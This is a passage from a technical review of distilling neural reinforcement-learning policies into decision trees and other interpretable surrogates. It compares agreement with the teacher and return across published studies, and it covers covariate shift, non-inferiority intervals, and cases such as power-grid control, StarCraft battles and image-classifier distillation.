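The variable `first` holds the step of first disagreement. By the earlier first-disagreement argument, if both policies are deterministic, the share of episodes without any disagreement must be the same in the surrogate's rollouts as in the teacher's recorded episodes, apart from chance. A large difference points to a bug, such as a tree that receives its inputs on a different scale during play. The step of first disagreement also helps interpret the agreement figure. Suppose two trees each disagree with the teacher ten times in a 200-step episode, so agreement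 is 95%. If the first disagreement comes at step 10, the tree still agrees 95% of the time afterwards. If it comes at step 150, agreement from there on is only 80%, which suggests that the tree imitates the teacher poorly once it leaves the teacher's path.

Researchers use a similar loop to compare two trained agents. The algorithm in *I Don't Think So* runs once with each agent choosing the actions, which yields two sets of disagreement states. For a teacher and its tree, the run where the teacher chooses gives teacher-state agreement, and the run where the tree chooses gives surrogate-state agreement. The drop from the first to the second shows how much covariate shift affects the tree's agreement.

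### Where the teacher's answer is no guide

Surrogate-state agreement uses the teacher's action as the standard in every state, even those the teacher never encountered in training. A network may play badly from such states even if it plays very well from its usual ones.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how often agents fail when they take over from states that other agents reached. They trained 160 agents, ten with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots. Each agent played 200 episodes, and states for the other agents to take over were sampled from the better half of these. A test counted as a failure if the robot fell before a set number of further steps had passed. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, agents trained with PPO failed from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had produced, but from only 3.9% of the states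 they had produced themselves. On the four-legged Ant, which rarely falls over, PPO agents failed from 3.5% of other PPO agents' states. Each humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a different posture, so an agent that took over first had to correct a posture it had never seen.

A tree that copies a network should stay closer to that network's states than an independently trained agent does, so the 81.6% figure is not an estimate for distillation. It does show that a high return is not evidence of competence in unfamiliar states, which is why the loop includes takeover steps. If the teacher takes over from the surrogate's state and recovers, its action there is worth copying. If the teacher fails from a state where the surrogate carries on successfully, the teacher is a worse guide there than the surrogate. If both fail, recovery may have been impossible. In the last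 two cases, agreement still measures how closely the surrogate copies the network, but disagreement does not show that the surrogate made a mistake.

The teacher's action values can help identify states from which it would fail. For agents trained with SAC, an algorithm that learns action values, Lan and colleagues found an average value of 103 in the humanoid states from which the agents went on to fail, 305 in those from which they succeeded, and 590 in the states the agents reached on their own. The values varied widely within each group, so a single value is weak evidence that the agent will fail.

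Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, suspected the same problem in trees that predict the teacher's action values with a linear formula in each leaf. For each of three tasks, they trained two teachers with similar returns but different tolerance for noise in their action values. On cart-pole, both teachers had a return of 500. Trees that copied the less tolerant teacher scored 15 to 19, below the 21 from random pushing, while trees that copied the other scored 54 to 75. Green and Sheppard concluded that the trees push the network into regions where it has no robust policy.

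Their data allow a simpler explanation. By their measure of tolerance, the two cart-pole teachers tolerated random errors of roughly ±0.24 and ±0.45 in their action values before their return dropped. The trees' median error was between 1.1 and 3.3, which can reverse the order of two actions even in states familiar from the teacher's training. A takeover test would help decide between the explanations, because a teacher that balances the pole from states the tree reaches can still choose good actions there.

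### Surrogates that get stuck, and teachers that sample

Ross and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate an expert player of a Super Mario game, and the surrogate often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of getting free.

A surrogate that gets stuck can have almost any agreement score. Suppose a level lasts 1,000 steps and the surrogate disagrees with its teacher on five of the first 100. The fifth disagreement, at step 100, leaves Mario stuck against a pipe, and the surrogate outputs "run right" for the remaining 900 steps. A neural teacher that has never reached that position may also output "run right", which makes agreement 99.5%. If it outputs "jump" every time, agreement is 9.5%, although the surrogate's play and return are the same. Counting each distinct state only once removes most of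 the difference, giving 95.0% in the first case and 94.1% in the second, provided nothing else on the screen moves. The takeover test also helps, because a teacher that outputs "run right" stays stuck when it takes over, which shows that the 99.5% reflects agreement on a useless action.

Ross and colleagues found that letting the expert act a small fraction of the time during training gets Mario unstuck and produces more varied data. Doing this in a test would defeat the purpose, because the states would no longer come from the surrogate's actions alone.

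If the teacher samples its actions at random, its answer `b` is one of several it could have given, so the agreement figure needs a reference level. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which replaces a language-model agent with a small deterministic program, replays the teacher on the recorded information, measures how often a fresh draw matches the recorded action, and divides the program's agreement by that rate. In a rollout, one can do the same by querying the teacher twice in every state. The ratio can exceed 1. In the earlier example of a teacher with three possible actions, a tree that always takes the most probable one scores 0.6/0.46 ≈ 1.30.

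### Behavior cloning and DAgger across 40,000 surrogates

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of surrogates in rollouts, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They wrote three training methods as one algorithm with two settings, the number of rounds and whether to use VIPER's worst-action weights. One round gives behavior cloning, several rounds give DAgger, and several rounds with the weights give Q-DAgger, their name for VIPER's method. The algorithm divides a fixed budget of samples equally among the rounds, so a difference between cloning and DAgger on the same budget can't come from one having more data.

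They copied publicly available networks into 15 kinds of surrogate: linear policies, ordinary trees of five sizes up to 128 nodes, oblique trees of the same sizes, in which a node tests a weighted sum of the inputs, and four sizes of small network. This produced about 35,000 policies for eight classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for four Atari games in which the inputs were lists of objects instead of pixels. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and placed its return on a scale from a random agent to the teacher:

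$$\text{score} = \frac{R(\hat\pi) - R(\text{random})}{R(\pi^*) - R(\text{random})}.$$

A score of 0 means the surrogate is no better than random, and 1 means it is equal to the teacher. The scale also works when returns are negative, but it becomes unstable when the teacher is barely better than random because the denominator is close to zero.

Kohler and colleagues summarized the scores with the interquartile mean, the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. DAgger beat behavior cloning in classic control and MuJoCo. On Atari they compared only DAgger and Q-DAgger, and Q-DAgger did better. Scores differed much more between groups of tasks than between imitation methods. The axis of their chart is marked from 0.80 to 0.90 for classic control, from 0.08 to 0.32 for MuJoCo and from 0.08 to 0.20 for Atari. They say that the surrogates almost always match the teacher in classic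 control, which is generous if the middle half fall 10% to 20% short on average. The low scores elsewhere average over all 15 kinds of surrogate, including linear policies and four-node trees, and some individual surrogates did well. A few fairly simple ones reached the return that counted as solving the robot task HalfCheetah or the game Pong, but none did so in Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers.

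Calling an environment "solved" is a looser standard than parity with the teacher. Kohler and colleagues lowered some of the official thresholds, using 2,000 instead of 3,800 for Hopper because one of the available teachers earned a return of only 2,200.

The advantage of DAgger at equal sample size is good evidence that it matters which states a surrogate trains on. Kohler and colleagues attribute it to covariate shift. But they measured only return, so the gap doesn't show how often a cloned surrogate chooses the wrong action on its own states. For that, one would need both kinds of agreement for both surrogates. With invented figures:

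| | Agreement on the teacher's states | Agreement on the surrogate's own states |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned tree | 96% | 71% |
| DAgger tree | 92% | 90% |

In this pattern, the cloned tree is the better copy on states the teacher visits but the much worse one on states it visits itself, as covariate shift predicts. If the cloned tree instead agreed with the teacher 88% of the time on both sets of states, its lower return would need another explanation, such as a few mistakes that each lose a lot of reward.

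### What a successful teacher's episodes leave out

Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, investigated why some of their trees had failed after training on recordings of excellent teachers. They found two faults in such recordings, both resulting from the teacher's success.

The first is oversampling. In the pendulum task, the policy must swing a hanging pole up and hold it upright. A good teacher does this quickly and then stays in a small region around the balance point for the rest of the episode. If the swing takes 40 of 200 steps, 80% of the recorded states are nearly the same, and they outweigh the few from the swing-up. A fixed-state test on these recordings has the same bias, so a tree that can hold the pole upright but never swing it up could score 80% or more.

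The second fault is omission. The recordings lack the unfavorable states that a successful teacher has learned to avoid.

They compared three ways of gathering training data, with 30,000 samples each:

- **Episodes (EPS)** uses only the teacher's own episodes, as in behavior cloning.
- **Bounding box (BB)** draws states at random from a box somewhat larger than the region the teacher visits, and asks the teacher for its action in each.
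- **Iterative (ITER)** starts with 20,000 samples from the teacher's episodes. In each of ten rounds it fits several trees, runs them, picks the one with the highest return, and adds 1,000 states from that tree's episodes with the teacher's actions as labels. This is close to DAgger, except that return decides which tree supplies the states.

They tested trees of depth 1 to 10 and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. The table gives the smallest depth at which the average return reached the threshold for a solved task. "10+" means that no tree up to depth 10 reached it.

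| Task | EPS, ordinary tree | ITER, ordinary tree | EPS, oblique tree | BB, oblique tree | ITER, oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10+ | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 7 |
| LunarLander | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 2 | 2 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
| Pendulum | 10+ | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

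For oblique trees, the iterative scheme (ITER) was at least as good as the other two schemes on every task. For ordinary trees, which test one variable at a time, it lowered the depth needed to reach the return threshold only on Pendulum. Sampling the right states therefore helped mainly when the tree could represent the teacher's actions in those states. ITER may still have raised the returns of some ordinary trees, but by too little to reach the threshold.

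The bounding box failed because it included states the teacher never visits, where the teacher's actions can be wrong. This problem can also affect surrogate-state agreement. In MountainCar, the teacher accelerates to the right for no good reason in a region of positions and velocities that its own episodes never enter. The box included that region, so the trees learned the wrong action there and needed more depth. Random states may also be physically impossible. Acrobot describes its two angles by their cosines and sines, and most random pairs of values between −1 and 1 aren't the cosine and sine of any angle. This may have contributed to the scheme's failure there.

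Engelhardt and colleagues give few exact returns, but those they give are close to the teachers'. On CartPole, the oblique trees from BB and ITER earned the maximum of 500 at every depth. On MountainCar, the teacher averaged −101.2, ITER's depth-1 tree −104.1 and its depth-2 tree −106.9. On the continuous version, the teacher averaged 93.5, the depth-1 tree 94.2 and the depth-2 tree 93.7. Engelhardt and colleagues describe the shallow trees as generally slightly better than the teacher, but on the discrete version the trees were slightly worse. A second return reported for a depth-1 MountainCar tree from ITER, also over 100 episodes, is −107.5. It may come from the same tree or from another built by the same method. Either way, the two depth-1 returns differ by 3.4, which is more than the 2.9 between the first one and the teacher's.

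### How close is equal?

A claim that a tree matches a network's return should come with an estimate of measurement error. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and judged tree and network to be similar on most tasks. They report each average with a spread, but they don't define the spread or give the number of episodes. The size of the spread suggests that it is a standard deviation across episodes.

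If $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations for the teacher and the surrogate, and each plays $n$ independent episodes, a 95% interval for the return difference is approximately

$$\hat\Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}{n}}.$$

The last column of this table uses that formula and assumes 100 episodes for each policy. The other columns are from Ringer and Tokic, with the tree's return subtracted from the teacher's.

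| Task | Teacher | Tree | Difference | Interval for $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 | 2 | −8 to 12 |
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 | 12 | 0.4 to 23.6 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 | 1 | −1.9 to 3.9 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 | 33 | −14 to 80 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 | 26 | 3 to 49 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 2,102 | 1,880 to 2,324 |

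The spread measures how much the return varies from one episode to the next, so running more episodes does not shrink it. The interval measures uncertainty about the average return and narrows as $n$ grows. Overlapping spreads are therefore not evidence that the surrogate matches the neural policy's average return. On the continuous LunarLander, the spreads overlap almost completely, yet with 100 episodes the interval for the difference in average return would exclude zero.

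An interval that includes zero isn't evidence of parity either, because a small enough test can produce one. With ten episodes instead of 100, Pendulum's interval would run from about −114 to 180, which is compatible with a tree whose return is twice as negative as its teacher's. To claim parity, an evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin before seeing the results, which is the largest loss of return that wouldn't matter in use, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. If the tree will replace the network, a gain is welcome, so only the upper end has to be below the margin. This one-sided version is a non-inferiority test.

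Take a margin of 5% of the distance between a random agent and the teacher. With the random returns that Green and Sheppard measured (21 for CartPole, −200 for MountainCar and −500 for Acrobot), the margins are about 24, 5 and 21 points. All three trees would pass. The CartPole tree would pass only just, even though its interval excludes zero, so it is measurably worse than the teacher and still close enough. On Pendulum a margin of 25 points would be far out of reach with 100 episodes. For an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at the usual 5% level, when the two policies are in truth equal, one needs about

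$$n = \frac{6.2\,(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2)}{m^2}$$

episodes per policy, where $m$ is the margin. For Pendulum this gives roughly 560, and for MountainCar with its margin of 5 about 55.

Starting both policies from the same states reduces the number of episodes needed when much of the variation in return comes from the starting state. If the two policies' returns have a correlation of 0.8, Pendulum needs about 200 episodes instead of 560.

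An average can also hide whether a loss comes from many small shortfalls or a few large failures. The CartPole tree's 488 ± 59 could mean that it lasted all 500 steps in 96% of episodes and dropped the pole around step 200 in the rest. The interquartile mean over episodes would then be exactly 500, because it excludes the lowest quarter, which would contain every failure. Kohler and colleagues apply the interquartile mean to averages over 100 episodes, where it limits the influence of a few freak training runs, but applied to single episodes it would hide rare falls.

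### Margins and selection in practice

Ringer and Tokic's method prunes the distilled tree under a non-inferiority rule. It repeatedly removes the least-visited parts, reruns the smaller tree, and keeps the change if the return hasn't fallen too far. One parameter caps the drop allowed per step as a share of the original tree's return, and another sets an absolute floor.

The rule compares averages without accounting for their uncertainty, so a tree can pass through a lucky set of episodes. It also compares each tree with the original tree or the previous step, so it ignores the loss from distillation. On Walker2d, the original tree had already lost more than half of the teacher's return. Because each step allows a further drop, small losses add up until the return reaches the floor. On the continuous LunarLander, the original tree with 1,024 leaves had a return of 236.5, and a later step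 with 121 leaves had 136.8. If Ringer and Tokic list only trees that passed the rule, the floor was at most 58% of the original return, and few users would call that non-inferior. Further pruning then brought the return back up to 206.4 at 32 leaves. A fixed margin relative to the teacher's return would prevent most of this drift.

Choosing the best of several surrogates by measured return creates another bias, because the winner's return is probably an overestimate. Suppose ten trees are equally good, and their returns have a standard deviation of 58 across episodes, as for Ringer and Tokic's tree on the discrete LunarLander. Each tree's average over 100 episodes then has a standard error of 5.8, and the highest of the ten averages will exceed the true return by about 9 points on average. Kohler and colleagues avoided this bias by saving the best surrogate of each kind and running it for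 100 new episodes, which served as a separate test set.

All these intervals describe one teacher and one tree. A claim that a method reaches parity needs several teachers, because training the same network again with another random seed gives a different policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, used several teachers to test programs made of logical rules. The environment was a small grid world with a key and a door and 16,944 reachable states, and he computed the returns exactly, without sampling episodes. For 15 teachers whose training he had cut short, he compared each program with its own teacher. Every program had the higher return, by 0.100 on average, with an interval from 0.096 to 0.104. Part of that margin may have come from the teachers sampling their actions at random, whereas the programs copied each teacher's most probable action and were then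 edited further to raise their return. A teacher that samples can have a higher or lower return than the same network always taking its most probable action, so a claim of parity should state which version it means.

Parity also applies only to the environments tested. In a second key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán distilled a teacher on an 8-by-8 grid. Decision trees that used absolute cell coordinates matched the logical rules on that grid but had zero return on any other size. The rules, which refer to objects and their relations, had an interquartile mean return of 0.947 on a 6-by-6 grid and 0.988 on a 16-by-16 grid.

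### What the studies measured

Return parity can coexist with a large difference in the states the two policies visit. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pendulum tree matched its teacher's return, but the network held the pole almost still near the vertical, while the tree let it swing between two angles on either side. (They give these as about ±0.5 radians, which must be a slip, since an episode ends at ±0.21.)

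| Study | Return in rollouts | Comparison of actions or values |
|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues | 100 episodes per surrogate | None |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | 100 episodes, ten seeds | None |
| Ringer and Tokic | Number of episodes not given | None |
| Al-Tamari and Kadour | 50 episodes | Size of the force, on recorded states |
| Green and Sheppard | 100 episodes for each of five trees | Error in action values, on 10,000 further steps |
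| Garrido-Merchán | Exact in the small grid world | Disagreement rate, weighted by the teacher's visits |

The first three studies report only return, and none of the six reports surrogate-state agreement. Engelhardt and colleagues use return to measure fidelity to the teacher, although many of their trees got higher returns than the teacher, which an exact copy can't do.

ITER collects the data needed for the missing figure, surrogate-state agreement. In every round, it asks the teacher for its actions in 1,000 states from the best tree's episodes. The share of those states in which the tree chose the same action estimates its agreement, and the test is fair because the tree hasn't trained on them yet. One variant of ITER kept only the states where the two actions differed, so it must have compared them. Any DAgger implementation can report the same figure for each round's surrogate, and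 one more set of rollouts gives it for the final one. At 90% agreement, 1,000 independent states would give a standard error of about one percentage point, but states from the same episode resemble each other, so the real error is larger. The cluster bootstrap that *Staged Semantic Distillation* uses for its agreement ratio accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related observations, in this case episodes, and recomputing the figure each time.

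## Studies where agreement and return point in different directions

Few studies of distilled policies report both agreement and return for the same surrogates. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports both for a decision tree and a larger model built from many trees. The tree matched the teacher's actions much more often than the larger model did, but the two surrogates earned almost the same reward, and both earned more than the teacher.

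### Keeping a power grid running

The task is to run a simulated transmission grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads connect to metal conductors called busbars. Moving one to another busbar changes how power flows through the rest of the grid. The policy chooses among 219 actions of this kind. A line's loading, $\rho$, is its load as a fraction of its thermal limit, and a line that stays above 1 may disconnect, which pushes its power onto other lines. An episode lasts up to 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks. The reward increases with survival and spare line capacity and decreases with overloads, illegal actions and blackouts.

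The teacher was a PPO network trained for 200,000 steps. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained the surrogates only on states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the teacher's action probabilities and stored each as a separate example, so the same state could appear with different labels. They fitted one tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 larger trees. The single tree has 199 nodes and the forest has 190,628.

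| | No action | Teacher | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the teacher's top action | | | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Action among the teacher's top three | | | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Mean reward | 1,821.5 | 4,529.9 | 5,584.0 | 5,580.6 |
| Mean steps survived | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 | 4,728 |
| Median steps survived | 1,087 | 4,549 | 6,048 | 6,048 |
| Episodes lasting three weeks, of 100 | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |

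The reward and survival figures come from 100 episodes that Dmitruka and Freivalds held back from training. Using the earlier formula, the 95% interval for the tree's gain of 1,054 over the teacher is about 396 to 1,712, so the gain is unlikely to be due to a lucky set of episodes. However, these results come from a single teacher.

The tree and the forest differ by 15 points in agreement, but by only two steps out of about 472,800 in total survival. They therefore probably took the same actions in nearly every state where the choice affected survival. Their differences on the test set may be in states that neither reaches when it acts, or in choices that have no effect. Surrogate-state agreement would help to test this explanation, but the study doesn't report it.

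Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the forest does worse on agreement because it smooths over the contradictory labels, while the small tree predicts the most common action. Leaf size may be part of the reason. Suppose the teacher gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 throughout some region of states. A leaf that covers hundreds of examples will almost always store the first action. A leaf that holds only the three examples from a single state will store it 56% of the time, if ties break at random. The forest's trees have 954 leaves on average, so many of them hold few examples, although combining 100 trees offsets some of the noise.

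The tree's 78.3% agreement with the teacher should also be compared with that of a policy that always chooses the teacher's most common action. The teacher used 149 different actions in the stressed states, but it chose action 147, which reconfigures one substation, about 2,700 times, and the next most common action about 1,540 times. According to the paper, one leaf near the top of the tree receives 89.6% of the samples and predicts action 147. If the tree doesn't split further at that leaf and the test states have the same mix, a policy that always chose action 147 would differ from the tree in at most 10.4% of states. It would therefore match the teacher in at least 67.9% of them, which is more than the forest does.

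### A better controller and a less faithful copy

The tree earns 1,054 more points than the teacher, so it is not a perfect copy, which would earn the same. The action gaps over the states the tree visits must add up to −1,054, so the tree took actions the teacher would not have taken, and on balance they were better.

The survival figures also set a minimum for the disagreement. Let $\delta$ be the share of the teacher's episodes that contain at least one step where the teacher's action differs from the tree's. If the teacher draws its actions at random, the action that counts is the one it draws. The chance of any event can differ between the two policies by at most $\delta$. The tree lasted three weeks in 59 episodes and the teacher in 37, so $\delta$ must be at least about 22%, subject to sampling error. The true share is surely much higher.

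The gain is useful to an operator who wants to replace the network, but it makes the tree a worse guide to that network. In one test episode, an overload spread through the grid and the network lost control at around step 3,700, while both surrogates kept going until about step 4,800. Because the tree survived past step 3,700, studying it is a poor way to find out why the network failed there.

The tree also relies on different information than the teacher does. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured permutation importance, which scores an input by shuffling its values among the states and recording how much the policy's output worsens. For the teacher, the most important input was the loading of line 11, and the most important group of inputs was the line loadings. For both surrogates, the most important input was the busbar that element 8 of the grid is connected to, and the most important group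 was the busbar assignments. Of the 20 inputs that contribute most to the tree's splits, 14 describe busbars and two describe line loadings.

Part of this shift may come from the training data, in which every stored state has a line above 85% of its limit. This removes much of the variation in loading that a tree could otherwise split on. Busbar assignments also reflect earlier switching, so they carry information about what the teacher has already done. Spencer and colleagues' braking driver relied on a similar shortcut, with worse consequences. Shuffling can also mislead when inputs are correlated, as loadings and busbar assignments are, because it creates physically impossible combinations. Dmitruka and Freivalds see an advantage in the tree's rules, since operators think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar, but they add that such rules may transfer badly to situations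 with the same busbar assignments and different electrical conditions.

An episode with a high total reward can also include an unsafe moment. In another episode, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly pushed one line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so the episode still counted as a complete success.

### Why the surrogates earned more

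Dmitruka and Freivalds' most convincing explanation is that the teacher was only partly trained and chose its actions too randomly. Its entropy, which measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are, fell from about 5.35 at the start of training to 1.40 at the end. The maximum for 219 actions is 5.39, and 1.40 is the entropy of a choice among about four equally likely actions. A policy that samples from such probabilities often takes its second or third most likely action. The surrogates always take the same action in the same state, and each leaf stores the action that was most common over many draws. This would explain why two surrogates of such different sizes earned the same reward.

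Measuring the teacher's return when it always takes its top action would have tested this explanation. If that version also earned about 5,580, most of the gain would come from removing the randomness rather than from the trees. The paper doesn't report how the teacher chose its actions in the 100 episodes. If it sampled them, agreement compares the surrogates with the teacher's top action, while return compares them with a policy that often takes a different action.

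They also credit the filter, because it keeps calm states from crowding out the decisions that matter. That helps explain how a tree with 100 leaves could do well, but not how it could do better than its teacher, because a surrogate that copied the teacher perfectly in the stressed states would also copy the teacher's mistakes there. The filter could also have helped unintentionally. The surrogates never trained on calm states, so their actions there depend on what they learned elsewhere and may happen to be better than the teacher's.

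The remaining explanation is that trees are well suited to yes-or-no inputs such as busbar assignments. The forest's equal reward doesn't test this, since the forest also consists of trees. Fitting a small neural network to the same examples would test it, because if the network also beat the teacher, the gain could not depend on using trees. A policy that always takes action 147 would also be a useful comparison, since it is a more demanding baseline than doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn against generalizing and say that training the teacher longer might change the outcome.

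### Image classifiers with equal accuracy and different answers

Image classifiers can also perform about equally well while giving different answers, and this is easier to study in classifiers than in policies because every test example has a correct answer. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled networks into students of the same design. In their main experiments, the students learned only from the teacher's outputs, not from the correct labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the teacher classified 74.8% of test images correctly and the student 75.3%, but they gave the same answer on only 85.5%.

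Their test on film reviews shows where the disagreements go. The teacher judged 79.4% of the reviews correctly and the student 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. A review is either positive or negative, so whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The figures then determine the rest:

- The student was right and the teacher wrong on 7.3% of reviews.
- The teacher was right and the student wrong on 6.3%.

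These shares differ by one point, which is the gain in accuracy, and add up to the 13.5% disagreement. Positive and negative action gaps offset each other in the same way.

Stanton and colleagues found that copying a teacher more closely can raise or lower a student's accuracy, depending on the teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they added artificially generated images to the student's training set, which raised agreement. When the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, accuracy fell as agreement rose, because the student lost an advantage it had over the teacher. When the teacher combined three networks and was much more accurate than any single one, the student's accuracy rose slightly.

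Stanton and colleagues introduced a control that studies of policies could borrow. Two accurate classifiers agree often because both are often right. A model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of examples, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled a second student from an independently trained teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. In many cases it agreed nearly as often as the student distilled from that teacher. The equivalent for a tree is to train a second network with another random seed, distill a tree from it, and test that tree against the first network. If this tree and the one distilled from the first network both score about 78%, the score reflects what any competent policy does in those states, and we can learn little from it about the first network in particular.

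### Two follow-up studies

Later studies differ on how closely performance and agreement are linked. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled large language models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the students' performance and their agreement with the teacher's final answers was negative on all six mathematics benchmarks, but statistically significant on only two (−0.63 and −0.37). On eight tests of common sense it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. They also found no significant link between performance and how much the students' written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's.

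These correlations are hard to interpret because the paper uses "student performance" both for accuracy and for the improvement that distillation brings. They also cover students of different sizes, and agreement after distillation was lower for larger students, so the correlations may reflect size as much as any effect of copying.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave the student the same design as the teacher and varied the amount of training data. For each amount, they trained one student on the teacher's outputs and another on the correct labels, then compared the two students' accuracy and agreement with the teacher. Across data sets, the gains in agreement from distillation correlated strongly with the gains in accuracy, although agreement never reached 100%. The gains were largest when data were scarce. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth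 of the teacher's training data, the student trained on labels reached 35.4% and distillation added 25.5 points. With all the data, the student trained on labels reached 74.4% and distillation added 2.1 points.

The two sets of results are compatible, although Lanzillotta and colleagues present theirs as a revision of the earlier conclusion. A student with little data can learn a lot from its teacher, just as a single network can from a combination of three. When the student could do about as well without the teacher, copying it more closely adds little, or removes an advantage.

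For trees used as controllers, whether higher agreement improves return also depends on whether the tree currently earns less or more than its teacher. On the robot task Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned less than half of its teacher's return, so it would almost certainly earn more as it approached perfect agreement. On the power grid task, the tree earned a reward of 5,584 and its teacher earned 4,530, so copying the teacher perfectly would lower the tree's reward.

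Image classifiers differ from control policies in other ways. If two classifiers disagree on 14.5% of images, their accuracies can differ by at most 14.5 points, but the difference in return between two policies has no such limit. Low agreement also has different causes. Stanton and colleagues traced it mainly to training, which failed to find a matching student even though one existed. In one experiment, a student with the teacher's exact design agreed with it on only 83.3% of the training data after 5,000 passes, but on nearly 100% when its starting weights were close enough to the teacher's final ones. A tree with enough leaves can reproduce any consistent set of labels, so a small tree's disagreements come mostly from its size, the shape of its splits and, in the power grid, the contradictory labels.

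### Putting agreement into the training signal

A tree meant to explain a network can be rewarded for agreeing with it. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) did this in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, for teachers that play small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They had observed that extracted policies drift away from their teachers. In a battle of two weak units against one strong enemy, a tree extracted with VIPER matched the teacher only about 40% of the time. They attribute this to VIPER's training objective, which weights each disagreement by the return it could lose and so leaves the tree free to differ from the teacher where that loss would be small.

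Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

$$U(s) - \eta\,\big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2,$$

where $U(s)$ is the discounted return from state $s$, the two terms in the bracket are the probabilities that the teacher and the surrogate give to the action $a$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. If both policies are deterministic and $a$ is the teacher's action, the squared difference is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they match. The coefficient $\eta$ is then the price of a disagreement in units of return, and it is the same in a critical state as in a harmless one.

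FIPE lets a mixture of teacher and surrogate play, fits a new surrogate to the enlarged data, and keeps it only if its score, including the penalty, is better than the old one's. It also keeps a library of up to ten surrogates and ranks them by short test matches. The table shows the results for battles of three against three and eight against eight. Besides trees, FIPE trained a nearest-neighbor model, which takes the action stored with the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between actions.

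| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 v 3 | Wins, 3 v 3 | Agreement, 8 v 8 | Wins, 8 v 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbor | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the small battle, the FIPE tree's agreement was about 18 points higher than the DAgger tree's and its win rate was 10 points higher, so the penalty didn't lower its return below that of the other extraction methods. But the comparison can't show that the penalty caused the gain. FIPE also selects surrogates by test matches, which can raise the win rate even without the penalty. Running FIPE with $\eta = 0$ would separate the two effects.

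In the large battle, all five surrogates have agreement between 76.5% and 79.1%, but their win rates range from 0.7% to 78.8%. The surrogate with the highest agreement won 24% of its matches. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine differ by less than half a point in agreement and by 78 points in win rate. This is likely because the paper's formula averages agreement over the teacher's states, while a surrogate that loses units early ends up in states the teacher seldom sees, which count little toward the average. The same pattern could also arise if some disagreements reduce the chance of winning more than others.

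Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty needn't reduce return, because it shrinks towards zero as the surrogate learns from more data and comes to match the teacher. This holds only if the surrogate can match the teacher. A small tree has a limited number of leaves, and a leaf used to remove a harmless disagreement can't also remove one that lowers return. Liu and colleagues concede that their surrogates win less often than the teacher and can't fully replace it.

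They also average agreement and normalized reward into one score. A surrogate with an agreement of 0.9 and a reward of 0.5 scores 0.7, the same as one with an agreement of 0.5 and a reward of 0.9. The first may be a useful explanation of the network and the second a useful replacement for it, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

### Identical behavior with different internals

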